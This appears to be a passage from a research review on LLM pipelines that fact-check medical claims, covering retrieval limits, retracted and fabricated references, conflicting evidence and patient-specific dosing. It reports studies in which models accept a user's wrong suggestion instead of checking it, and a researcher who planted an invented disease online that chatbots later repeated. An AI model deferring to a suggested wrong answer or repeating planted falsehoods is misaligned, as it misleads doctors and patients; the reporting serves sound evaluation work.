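### Judgements that the pipeline couldn't trace

Even with the right document, a pipeline has to find the right passage. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institutes of Health tested this in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, using 97 randomised trials of mental health programmes. They gave three OpenAI models the text of each trial report and had them assess the trial's risk of bias. The models filled in a standard form, with questions such as whether treatment was assigned at random, and explained each answer.

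A pipeline then checked the answers against the same report. It split the report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters and used BM25 to pick five for each answer. Each query combined the form's question with the model's answer and explanation. GPT-5 acted as the judge and labelled each answer supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope.

The models usually agreed with Cochrane's human reviewers on direction. Liang and colleagues report 90% to 98% agreement in their summary, but their detailed results show 78% to 83% for two of the form's five areas, missing data and how researchers measured the outcome. Exact agreement on severity was much lower, at 42% to 71%. Yet the judge found support for only 60% to 65% of the answers. GPT-5's overall verdicts on bias were all in the right direction, but their rate of support was 37 percentage points lower than their accuracy.

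### What "not found" means

Liang and colleagues count every contradicted or not-found answer as a hallucination, which gives a rate of 34% to 37%. That is a reasonable label if the aim is to measure what a reader can trace to a quoted passage. As an estimate of how much the models made up, it is too high, because "not found" has at least three possible causes:

- **The model invented the claim.** It might write that an independent statistician drew up the random sequence when the report never mentions one.
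- **The claim is a sound inference.** If a report says that participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own mood, a reader can infer that their expectations may have affected the ratings. No sentence in the report has to spell this out.
- **The search failed.** The supporting sentence may be in a sixth passage, or in a table that the software garbled, or in words that don't match the query.

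Some true claims can't have a supporting passage because they are about what a report omits. A common finding in this kind of assessment is that the report does not identify who assigned the treatments, and the only way to confirm this is to read the whole report. The models had the report, but the judge was given only five passages, or at most 7,000 characters.

A little arithmetic shows why the support rate alone can't separate these causes. If the judge makes no mistakes,

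share supported = share of claims that the document backs × share of those whose passage the search finds

Suppose a check reports that 63% of claims are supported. The document might support only 63% of them, and the search found every supporting passage. The document might instead support 90%, and the search found the passage for 70% of those, since 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Either way, 37 of every 100 claims are marked "not found", but the document supports none of those 37 in the first case and 27 of them in the second.

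The study contains evidence for both explanations. The share of supported answers rose substantially when the judge received three passages instead of one, and again with five. Some answers were therefore counted as hallucinations with one passage because the search had failed, and ten passages would probably have supported more. The models' reasoning also mattered. When GPT-5 filled in the forms with minimal reasoning, the share of supported answers fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7%, with no comparable change in the search scores.

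Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate failed searches from unsupported claims. An evaluator could estimate how often the search fails by adding claims whose supporting passages are already known. If the search finds 70% of those passages, about 30% of supported claims will be marked "not found" because the search missed the evidence.

The label also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-3.5 put many more answers in the "out of scope" category than GPT-5 did. Liang and colleagues think that models with weaker reasoning may abstain when the evidence is indirect.

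The term "not enough information" also has different meanings in different test sets. Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) point out in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* that in SciFact it means that a small, fixed collection of articles doesn't settle the claim. In HealthFC, which comes from articles by human fact-checkers, it means that no evidence exists anywhere or that the evidence conflicts. Whatever label it uses, a pipeline that finds too little evidence after a few searches has shown only that the articles it retrieved don't settle the claim, as in SciFact, not that nobody has studied the question.

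A "not found" result should lower a doctor's confidence in the check more than in the claim. How much it should count against the claim depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if there was any. It counts more against a claim about a common drug's standard dose, which any reference work would list, than against one about the drug's use in a rare disease. A useful report would show what the pipeline searched, on what date, and whether it used full articles or only abstracts.

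### Abstracts and paywalls

Many searches don't retrieve the full article. Wang, Ma and Ni's agent reads only titles and abstracts because full papers are long and not consistently available. Deka and Singh also retrieved only titles and abstracts. Abstracts often leave out dose adjustments, so a judge that reads nothing else could approve the claim about apixaban's standard dose without any sign of an exception.

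Liang and colleagues had access to trial reports through their institution's library subscriptions, but only 97 of the 113 trials in the Cochrane review had both an accessible full report and complete human ratings. A commercial pipeline without those subscriptions would probably have access to fewer full reports.

Paywalls don't seem to stop chatbots from finding studies. After Liu and colleagues accounted for size, age and citation rate, open-access studies were no more likely than others to appear in the chatbots' lists. But the test measured only whether a chatbot listed a study, which it can do after reading just the abstract or another site's summary, without seeing the details a check might need.

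### Stopping at the first agreeable source

A search can also end too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which 76.5% of runs had search agents answering before they had gathered enough evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a judge with a prior expectation may stop once it finds weak supporting evidence, especially when the evidence is spread over many places. This is an interpretation of differences between test sets, and the study didn't measure how often judges stop early.

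The best measurements come from an artificial setting. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models small collections of invented documents, each about 17 words long, with a search tool and a limited number of steps. In one experiment, two documents on the first results page disagreed about the answer. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first than when the right one did, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full instead of searching for it, Xiao and Yu detected an effect in only one model. This suggests that a judge should read all the search results together, although the two conditions also differed in other ways.

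In another experiment, which more closely resembles a checking pipeline, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Compared with a question that contained no suggestion, accuracy fell by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 for GPT-5.6 Luna, while three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable change. The GPT models' searches were much less likely to return the evidence against the suggestion, possibly in part because their queries repeated the suggested name. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the contrary evidence, but still accepted the suggestion in about 45% of the runs in which it did so.

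The claim being checked acts as a suggested answer. A pipeline could therefore tell its model to look for evidence against the claim, as the medical version of the FIRE loop does when it writes queries. Xiao and Yu tested this instruction on several models that had received a wrong suggestion. Accuracy rose by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, and also rose for both GPT models. But MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened contrary evidence more often. A different instruction, to read at least one source on each side, barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy. The instruction to look for contrary evidence is easy to add, but it needs testing on the model that will use it.

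### Searching more than once

In a test by Wang, Ma and Ni, repeated searching clearly beat a single search on everyday health questions. Their agent writes a PubMed query, reads up to five abstracts and decides whether to search again, with a limit of five searches. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 reached the right verdict with different kinds of search.

| Search | SciFact | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|
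| None | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| A fixed embedding search of PubMed | 78.5% | 54.1% |
| Repeated PubMed searches, with a written report | 81.2% | 72.5% |
| Repeated Google searches (FIRE) | 82.7% | 74.0% |

The fixed search improved results on SciFact's research claims but made results on HealthFC worse than with no search. The verdicts GPT-5.2 did give on HealthFC were about as precise with the search (83%) as without it (84%), so the search doesn't seem to have led it to wrong verdicts very often. Accuracy fell mainly because GPT-5.2 more often replied that there was not enough information. Human fact-checkers had been able to settle these questions, so the search had failed in those cases.

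Google did slightly better than PubMed on both tests, perhaps because it also covers guidelines and health agencies. The open web also includes unreliable pages, which is a reason to limit the search to trusted sites. Vinod searched only trusted sites for facts that the original document left uncertain, and removing this web search lowered F1 from 66.7% to 62.0%.

A small model can learn to search better. Wang, Ma and Ni trained Qwen3.5-4B with rewards for correct verdicts, for queries that join keywords with "AND" or "OR", and for finding abstracts that bear on the claim. They penalised it for misquoting articles or citing ones it hadn't retrieved. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1% on SciFact and from 70.3% to 77.4% on HealthFC, which wasn't used in training. Both tests left out every claim whose correct label was "not enough information", so they didn't measure how well the model identifies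 questions that more searching wouldn't settle.

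## What happens when the sources are weak, outdated, false or in conflict?

Suppose a search finds three passages about a supplement for migraine. (All three are invented.) A blogger who sells the supplement writes, "It prevents migraines." A doctor reports that 12 patients had fewer attacks after they started taking it, but there was no comparison group. A Cochrane review of several trials concludes that it "may slightly reduce" the number of attacks.

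If the judge model checks only whether a passage supports the claim "the supplement prevents migraines", the review has no advantage over the blog. The model may even rate the blog higher, because the blog's wording matches the claim and the review is more cautious. An accurate judge model would label the claim "supported" by the blog and "partially supported" by the review. Under a rule like SourceCheckup's, where one supporting source is enough, the claim would pass because of the blog, which is the worst source.

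### Limiting the search to trusted sites

The simplest way to keep poor sources out is a list of permitted websites. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. The team put each question to three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, four times with the whole web available and four times with only the academy's website and its journals' site. They also asked OpenEvidence. Two neurologists rated the 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

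| System | Correct, open web | Correct, permitted sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| OpenEvidence (searches its own medical index) | 82.5% | – |

The list helped Sonar, the weakest model, the most, and cut its share of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7%. The share of wrong answers from the two stronger models hardly changed. Their gains came mainly from answers that would otherwise have been incomplete or slightly inaccurate, so in those models the list did little to prevent the errors most likely to hurt a patient.

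Sonar's citations fit the same pattern. Its odds of a better rating were half as high when it cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, and twice as high when it cited the academy or its journals. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source was clearly linked to ratings. These are correlations, and a hard question might both lead the search to blogs and make the answer worse.

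The test also favoured the list, because the questions came from guidelines on the permitted sites. Masanneck and colleagues argue that good sources in general explain the gain, since OpenEvidence searches a much wider medical literature and did about as well. But OpenEvidence's score is closer to the two stronger models' scores on the open web than to their scores with the list. Part of the gain probably came from sending the models to the pages that held the answers. The team suggests a fairer test that would use the same questions but permit only European guidelines.

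They didn't measure whether limiting sources to the list made the evidence less complete or less recent, but it probably did. Masimov and colleagues' pipeline, which could use only four guidelines, flagged some claims that other sources supported. A doctor who asks about a drug approved last month, or about a patient with both epilepsy and kidney failure, may need a page that isn't on a neurology list.

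### Retracted papers and old guidelines

Journals on a permitted list can still contain retracted papers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. For each paper, the researchers asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the journal had retracted the paper and why.

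ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace, which are made for researchers, didn't do this for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that such tools use databases that fall behind the retraction records. In overviews and article lists, the number of retracted papers presented without a warning ranged from 2 of 15 for Microsoft Copilot to 8 of 15 for SciSpace. Even the low figures may not reflect caution, since a tool may leave out a retracted paper simply because it didn't find it.

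Language models can't be relied on to identify retracted or flawed papers. In a 2025 study, Mike Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluate the quality of 217 articles that were retracted or otherwise of concern, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Journals announce retractions in separate notices, so the text of a retracted paper may be as convincing as before. Other researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which were retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers to the same prompt.

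When a program looks up an article's PMID or DOI to confirm that it exists, it can also check for a retraction notice in PubMed or in Crossref, which registers DOIs. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend such lookups but did not test them. They should work well for papers that journals have already retracted, but retraction can take a long time. *The Lancet* did not retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 report linking the MMR vaccine to autism, one of the 15 papers, until 2010. A lookup also won't flag a web page, review or guideline that still repeats a retracted finding.

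Old guidelines are a different problem, because a panel usually publishes a new edition without retracting the previous one, and copies of the old advice stay online. Some flags in Masimov and colleagues' audit came from differences between editions. Someone has to know both editions to decide whether the recommendation or the retrieved evidence is out of date. Peng and Feng suggest that systems record when they retrieved their evidence, what has changed since, and why.

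A pipeline could also give more weight to recent sources, but a page's publication date doesn't show how old its evidence is. An article from this year can repeat advice from 2015. And an old trial may still be the best evidence, because researchers have little reason to test a treatment against a placebo again once it has clearly worked.

### An invented disease

Some medical content online is false from the start. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg describes inventing a skin condition called bixonimania and putting material about it online, including preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The preprints contained obvious jokes and stated outright that the study was made up.

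Several chatbots later suggested bixonimania to users who described discoloured eyelids and long hours at a screen, though only after suggesting more common explanations. Osmanovic Thunström talks mainly about training data, so it isn't clear how much of this information the chatbots found by searching.

A peer-reviewed paper then cited the condition as real, which she believes made the chatbots more likely to accept it. The journal, *Cureus*, later retracted the paper, according to the Nurse.org article *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. Before the retraction, a pipeline that checked whether bixonimania existed could have found a journal article to support it.

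*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that including helpful documents in the search results could protect a model's answers to health questions even when harmful documents were also present. This should work for a false claim about a well-known drug, because researchers have written plenty about the drug, but it can't work for a newly invented disease, because nobody has had a reason to write that the disease doesn't exist.

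### Invented references in real papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched the biomedical literature for references to papers that don't exist, and published the results in *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 research letter in *The Lancet*. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, their automated system examined 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers.

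The problem is growing quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference:

| Published | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were becoming common. The timing suggests that these tools contributed but doesn't prove it, and Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible causes. The true numbers are probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many fabrications it missed.

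Most pipelines rely on testing whether a published paper says the same thing as the claim, and invented references in published papers weaken that test. Suppose a real article states that a drug is safe in severe kidney disease and cites an invented reference. A model repeats the sentence and cites the article. The article exists, the quotation matches, and the sentence supports the claim, so the claim passes every check even though there is no study behind it. To catch this, the pipeline would also have to look up the article's own reference.

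About one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, so a sentence picked at random is very unlikely to depend on one. Real references that don't support the sentence are probably a much bigger problem, judging by the guideline citations that Jin and colleagues checked with Med-V1. But fabricated references can spread. Other papers have already cited some of them, and some appear in systematic reviews. Retraction lookups would rarely flag the affected papers, because publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them by the time of the audit.

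### Can models reach the reviewers' conclusions?

Most weak evidence comes from real, unretracted studies that are too small or too poorly run to settle the question, and reviewers are trained to notice this. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do the same. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models received the studies behind the review's conclusion, as full text where openly available and otherwise as abstracts. The models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

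Of 24 models, DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers most often, on 62.4% of questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Larger models and models that reason at length didn't consistently do better, and additional medical training usually made results worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

The models did best when the reviewers had found a clear effect, and worst when they had called it uncertain. For example, one trial of a feeding practice in 87 premature babies recorded two cases of a serious bowel disease in one group and none in the other. The reviewers considered the effect uncertain, and only 1 of the 24 models agreed. Accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence, so the models were least reliable when the evidence was weak, which is when a doctor would most need a warning.

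DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 92% of questions when every study supported the review's conclusion, but on only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept what individual studies report. That is plausible, but the comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged what each study showed when read alone. If a question had only one study and that study was counted as agreeing with the review, DeepSeek V3 had already answered the question correctly.

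The marking may also have been too strict in places. Polzak and colleagues used the label "no difference" whenever reviewers reported "no significant difference", but a small trial with no significant difference can leave the effect uncertain. The better models most often confused "no difference" with "uncertain effect", and some of those mistakes may have been defensible.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, ran a larger test with questions from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. Without any sources, GPT-5 gave the reviewers' answer to 67.8% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini to 60.3%. When GPT-5 answered "no evidence", it was right only 30% of the time. It chose the correct one of five labels for the quality of the evidence in 38.8% of cases. Its accuracy was 79% for reviews with more than 100 citations and 59% for those with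 fewer than ten.

Both models improved when given the right abstract, GPT-4o-mini to 91.6% and GPT-5 to an estimated 93.2%. Wang and Chen retested GPT-5 only on 500 questions it had missed, and their estimate assumes that it would still get the others right. GPT-4o wrote the official answers, and 86 of the 100 checked by hand fully matched the abstract, so scores in the nineties are about as high as this test can measure.

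The two studies used different questions and models, but together they suggest that models are much better at reporting a reviewer's conclusion than at reaching it from the original studies. If a good review exists, a pipeline should find it and give it to the judge. This doesn't help when nobody has written a review, or when an important trial has appeared since the review.

GPT-4o-mini had mixed results on guidelines. When asked whether evidence supported American Heart Association recommendations, it answered correctly for 94% of them. This may have been an easy question, since most recommendations in a guideline presumably have some support. On a five-point scale for quality of evidence, it rated recommendations based on the best evidence just over 4 on average, and those based on limited data or expert opinion about 3.7. These averages are in the right order but too close together to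 sort individual recommendations reliably. On guidelines written as ordinary prose, its accuracy fell to 56.3%, and it recognised only 31.6% of the cases where the correct answer was "no".

### When a trial and a review disagree

All 24 models got one MedEvidence question wrong, which shows how a real, published trial can mislead a pipeline. The question was whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue more than a placebo. The only source was a trial in people with Parkinson's disease. Its abstract reports that fatigue scores fell significantly in the methylphenidate group, but the fall in the placebo group was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduces fatigue.

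A later Cochrane review used the same trial and found no difference between the groups. The trial report had compared each group with its own starting point, whereas the review compared the two groups with each other. Suppose scores fell by six points on the drug and four on the placebo (invented figures), and only the six-point fall was significant. The drug's benefit over the placebo would be two points, which could easily be chance.

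Suppose a pipeline checks the claim "methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease", and its search finds both papers. If it stops at the first passage that seems to settle the claim, its verdict depends on which paper appears first in the results. The table shows the verdicts expected from the two papers, not experimental results.

| Top search result | Pipeline stops there | Judge reads both papers carefully |
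|---|---|---|
| The trial | Supported | Contradicted |
| The review | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The right-hand column depends on the judge detecting that the review reanalysed the trial. A judge that only tallied papers would count one for the claim and one against.

The order of the evidence can still affect a judge that reads all of it. In Xiao and Yu's tests with very short invented documents, this effect nearly disappeared when models received all the evidence at once. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) found a larger effect with real web pages and six small open models. It used *HealthContradict* (2025), a set of 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it.

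| Pages the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Only the correct page | 91.6% |
| Only the incorrect page | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reversing the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Even in the better order, providing both pages was no more useful on average than providing none. Larger models may do better, but a pipeline can check for the problem with only one extra run of the judge, reversing the order of the passages and abstaining if the verdict changes. This wouldn't catch an error that appears in both orders.

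The models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether their answers were correct. When they had only the incorrect page, keeping just their most confident answers slightly lowered accuracy. This is a risk for pipelines like FIRE, which stop searching once the judge is confident enough.

Han and colleagues trained a detector to spot answers that were confident but wrong, and used it to decide when the model should abstain. When the model had only the incorrect page, accuracy on the quarter of questions that seemed safest to answer was an average of 33 points higher than when using confidence alone. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, and choosing the right one would require knowing whether the page was correct, which isn't known in a working pipeline. A detector trained across arrangements did no better than chance at spotting errors when the model had only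 the incorrect page.

### Weighing the evidence

A pipeline can report a conflict between sources instead of choosing a side. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that lists contradictory findings for the doctor and ranks conflicts between stronger study designs as more important. It treats two claims as contradictory if they describe opposite effects and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 but below 0.8.

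The upper similarity limit of 0.8 could be a serious weakness, because SCEPTER treats any pair of statements that scores above it as duplicates, even if they report opposite effects. "Methylphenidate reduces fatigue" and "methylphenidate increases fatigue" differ by one word and may well score above 0.8, in which case the system would discard the clearest contradictions.

Ranking sources by study design would correctly place the blog about the migraine supplement at the bottom. It would help less with the methylphenidate claim, because the trial had a placebo group and its flaw was in the analysis. It would also give a low rank to sound studies of harms, such as the one on colonoscopy complications.

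Polzak and colleagues prompted models to identify each study's design and population, and to grade the study on a scale from expert opinion up to systematic reviews of randomised trials. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. One possible reason is that the models answered from their own summaries of the studies, which may have left out details they needed.

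Showing the judge all the evidence should prevent it from basing its verdict on one unrepresentative study. But a long input is harder to use, and in MedEvidence all but the largest models became less accurate as the studies got longer. The judge also has to identify which papers describe the same study. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using cases such as the trials of erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. Researchers published the main results of the STRIVE trial and later a further analysis of it, while ARISE was a separate trial.

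When Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which paper came from an independent trial, it chose ARISE all ten times. But when they gave it the main STRIVE report and the later analysis in a separate task and asked for an overall judgement, it counted the later analysis as independent confirmation all five times. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. A pipeline with this fault would assign more confidence to a treatment if its researchers had split one trial into several papers.

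Adding study identifiers and telling the model to combine evidence by trial largely fixed this. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four of five attempts without the instruction and in none with it, and with the instruction it still gave credit to independent trials. But these were only two cases, and results for smaller models were mixed. Many papers give their trial's registration number, so a program could do some of the grouping before the judge reads anything. It would also need to link each review to the trials it includes, or the judge could count the methylphenidate trial twice. Grouping can't recover results from unpublished trials, so GRADE raters look for signs of missing results before deciding how far to trust the available evidence.

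## Can a check tell whether the advice fits this patient?

Nobody disputes the evidence that decides the apixaban case. It is in the US prescribing information, the official instructions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves for each drug. According to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, most people with atrial fibrillation take 5 mg twice daily. The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily for anyone with at least two of these characteristics:

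- age 80 or over,
- weight 60 kg or less,
- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

The woman in the example is 82 and weighs 55 kg, so she should take 2.5 mg whatever her level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

The chatbot was right about the drug's benefit, the standard dose and the patient's weight. Its only false claim is that she should take the standard dose. No single fact contradicts that claim, because neither her age nor her weight would change the dose on its own. To find the error, a judge model has to read the recommended dose, her age, her weight and the dosing rule together, and count how many of the rule's criteria she meets.

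A program could do the counting. Let *k* be the number of criteria the patient is known to meet and *u* the number for which the value is missing:

- If *k* ≥ 2, the dose is 2.5 mg.
- If *k* + *u* < 2, the dose is 5 mg.
- Otherwise, the dose depends on the missing value.

Here is the rule applied to five invented patients with atrial fibrillation:

| Age | Weight | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Dose, twice daily |
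|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 55 kg | Unknown | 2.5 mg |
| 82 | 70 kg | 1.0 | 5 mg |
| 82 | 70 kg | Unknown | Depends on the blood test |
| 79 | 55 kg | 1.6 | 2.5 mg |
| 79 | 70 kg | Unknown | 5 mg |

Creatinine is missing for three of these patients, but it matters only for the heavier 82-year-old. If a pipeline never abstained, its advice for that patient would be a guess. Abstaining whenever a value is missing would avoid this but waste the doctor's time on the other two patients.

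The rule also applies to only one use of the drug. For a blood clot in the leg or lung, the FDA recommends 10 mg twice daily for a week, then 5 mg twice daily, with no reduction for age or weight. A judge that had learned only that old, light patients take half the dose would flag correct advice for a woman of the same age and size who had a clot.

The right dose also depends on what other drugs the patient takes. Ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir raise the level of apixaban in the blood, so FDA tells doctors to halve a 5 mg or 10 mg dose for patients who take one of them, and to avoid the combination in patients already on 2.5 mg. If the woman were taking itraconazole for a fungal infection, even the corrected advice would be wrong.

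### Does the evidence apply to her?

Applicability means whether evidence from the people studied holds for the patient at hand. Checking it requires comparing the treatment as well as the patient. ARISTOTLE, the main trial of apixaban in atrial fibrillation, included people like her. But according to PrescriberPoint's *Apixaban Prescribing Information*, patients in the trial who met two of the three criteria for a lower dose received 2.5 mg, half the full dose. The trial therefore supports 2.5 mg for her and provides no direct evidence about the full dose. In PICO terms, the patient matches but the intervention doesn't, so a judge that compared only the patients would approve the wrong dose.

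The FDA advises against apixaban for people with an artificial heart valve because nobody had studied its safety and efficacy in these patients. A pipeline that looks for a passage about harm might find none and wrongly treat a recommendation to use apixaban as safe.

Even when the patient and the treatment both match the evidence, the benefit can be much smaller for one person than for another. Suppose a drug prevents a third of strokes and causes one extra serious bleed per 100 patients a year (invented figures). Among 100 patients with a yearly stroke risk of 6%, it prevents two strokes a year. Among 100 with a risk of 1.5%, it prevents only half a stroke a year but still causes one serious bleed. "The drug prevents a third of strokes" is true of both groups, so confirming it doesn't show which group should take the drug.

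### Separate labels for the general claim and the patient

Iqbal and colleagues built the September 2026 MedSNIP benchmark partly to distinguish claims that are true in general from claims that are true for a particular patient. They started with 276 model-written answers, about half to short consumer questions and half to exam-style case histories. Physicians had already labelled 5,755 single claims from these answers as true or false. Six annotators combined claims that depended on one another, leaving 2,524 units, some of which were still single claims. They then labelled each unit twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient or question at hand.

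The two labels differed for 124 units, or 4.9%. The annotation guide gives the example of a statement that clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, requires a two-week trial. This might be reasonable in general but false for a patient with treatment-resistant illness who needs a longer trial.

That sounds like a count of errors like the one in the apixaban answer, but most of the 124 were probably the reverse. The annotators labelled 13.6% of units false in general and only 10.5% false for the patient. Let *a* be the number that were false in general but true for the patient, and *b* the number that were true in general but false for the patient:

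*a* + *b* = 124

*a* − *b* ≈ (0.136 − 0.105) × 2,524 ≈ 78

If the annotators seldom used a third label, "ambiguous", then *a* is about 101 and *b* about 23. On this estimate, about 1% of units were advice that was right in general but wrong for the patient, and at most one answer in twelve contained such advice.

"The dose of apixaban is 2.5 mg twice daily" is false as a general statement but correct for the 82-year-old woman. A check that tests only whether a statement is generally true would flag this dose and pass the usual one, which is wrong for her.

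These counts are soft, because the annotators found the patient label harder to agree on. All six labelled the same 64 units, and Iqbal and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.662 for the general label and 0.472 for the patient label. The annotators had backgrounds in biomedical language processing. They could see the physicians' labels for single claims, but deciding what suits a patient requires clinical judgement. Some of the 124 differences may be mistakes.

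### Grouping the claims or showing the case

The benchmark also tests whether a judge does better when linked claims are kept together. Given only the text to judge, GPT-5.4 had an F1 for finding false statements of 0.321 with single claims and 0.431 with the annotators' groups. All six models tested improved, four of them statistically significantly. Among groups that joined several claims, the gain was largest for chains of reasons and conditions, where F1 rose from 0.304 to 0.387. The apixaban error is of this kind because the right dose depends on a condition.

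Weaker judges needed well-made groups of claims. When a model, rather than the annotators, grouped the claims, GPT-5.4 kept almost all of its gain (0.429), but four of the other five judges did worse than they had with single claims.

Showing GPT-5.4 the original question and the whole answer alongside the text it was judging was a simpler change, and it helped even more. The table gives F1 for false statements on 180 of the 276 answers, the largest of the three portions that Iqbal and colleagues report separately.

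| Judge | What it received | Single claims | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Only the claim or group | 0.302 | 0.433 |
| GPT-5.4 | Also the question and full answer | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | Only the claim or group | 0.328 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4o | Also the question and full answer | 0.338 | 0.301 |

Grouping claims made no difference for GPT-5.4 once it had the case. The older GPT-4o barely gained from the case with single claims and did much worse with groups. Developers using a strong judge should therefore start by giving it the case, while those using a weaker one should test both designs first.

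None of those results involved a search. When GPT-5.4 could search and gave a verdict on 97% of units, it scored 0.497 on 45 held-out answers, barely above its score without searching. The score rose clearly only at the strict confidence threshold, which left 39% of units undecided. Iqbal and colleagues sent the undecided units back to the judge that didn't search, but the improvement they saw during development did not carry over to the held-out answers.

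A pipeline that abstains on 39% of units can still be useful if a person reviews those units. The answers averaged about nine units each, so a doctor would have three or four to examine instead of nine. Whether this is safe depends on how many of the pipeline's remaining verdicts are wrong.

The searching judge was also instructed to treat each unit as a general medical statement and ignore whether it applied to the case, which limits what it can show about fit. It could catch the wrong apixaban dose only if the unit itself included the patient's age and weight.

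### Drugs that match the tumour but may not suit the patient

Cancer treatment provides a more direct test. A molecular tumour board chooses drugs partly on the basis of mutations in the tumour. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, published in October, wrote 500 synthetic cases of non-small cell lung cancer, each with a proposed drug. An auditing system has to give each proposal one of four labels:

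- **Supported:** the drug suits the mutation and the disease, and the case includes the information needed to judge it.
- **Needs review:** the drug suits the mutation, but something about the patient calls for an oncologist's judgement, such as very poor general health or many earlier treatments.
- **Unsupported:** the evidence doesn't back the drug for this mutation or cancer.
- **Insufficient information:** an important detail is missing.

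(Ashrafi and colleagues call the second label "partially supported", but it differs from the verdict of that name, which is about how much of a claim a passage backs.)

Of the 500 cases, 200 were sound and 300 had a planted fault, with 60 for each of five kinds of fault. The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with four prompts each. The prompts ranged from a plain request to a step-by-step checklist, and two included retrieved evidence. The team also tested its own auditor, a program that applies fixed rules and uses no language model. The table shows how often each gave the correct label.

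| Planted fault | Correct label | Language models | Rule-based auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doesn't match the mutation | Unsupported | 90–100% | 100% |
| Evidence is for a different cancer | Unsupported | 97–100% | 100% |
| Mutation isn't a proven target | Unsupported | 92–100% | 100% |
| Important detail is missing | Insufficient information | 0–58% | 87% |
| Answer omits a caution about the patient | Needs review | 0–17% | 93% |

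The language models nearly always detected a mismatch between the drug and the tumour. When the problem lay with the patient, they missed between 83% and 100% of the cases that needed review, while the auditor missed 4 of the 60 (6.7%).

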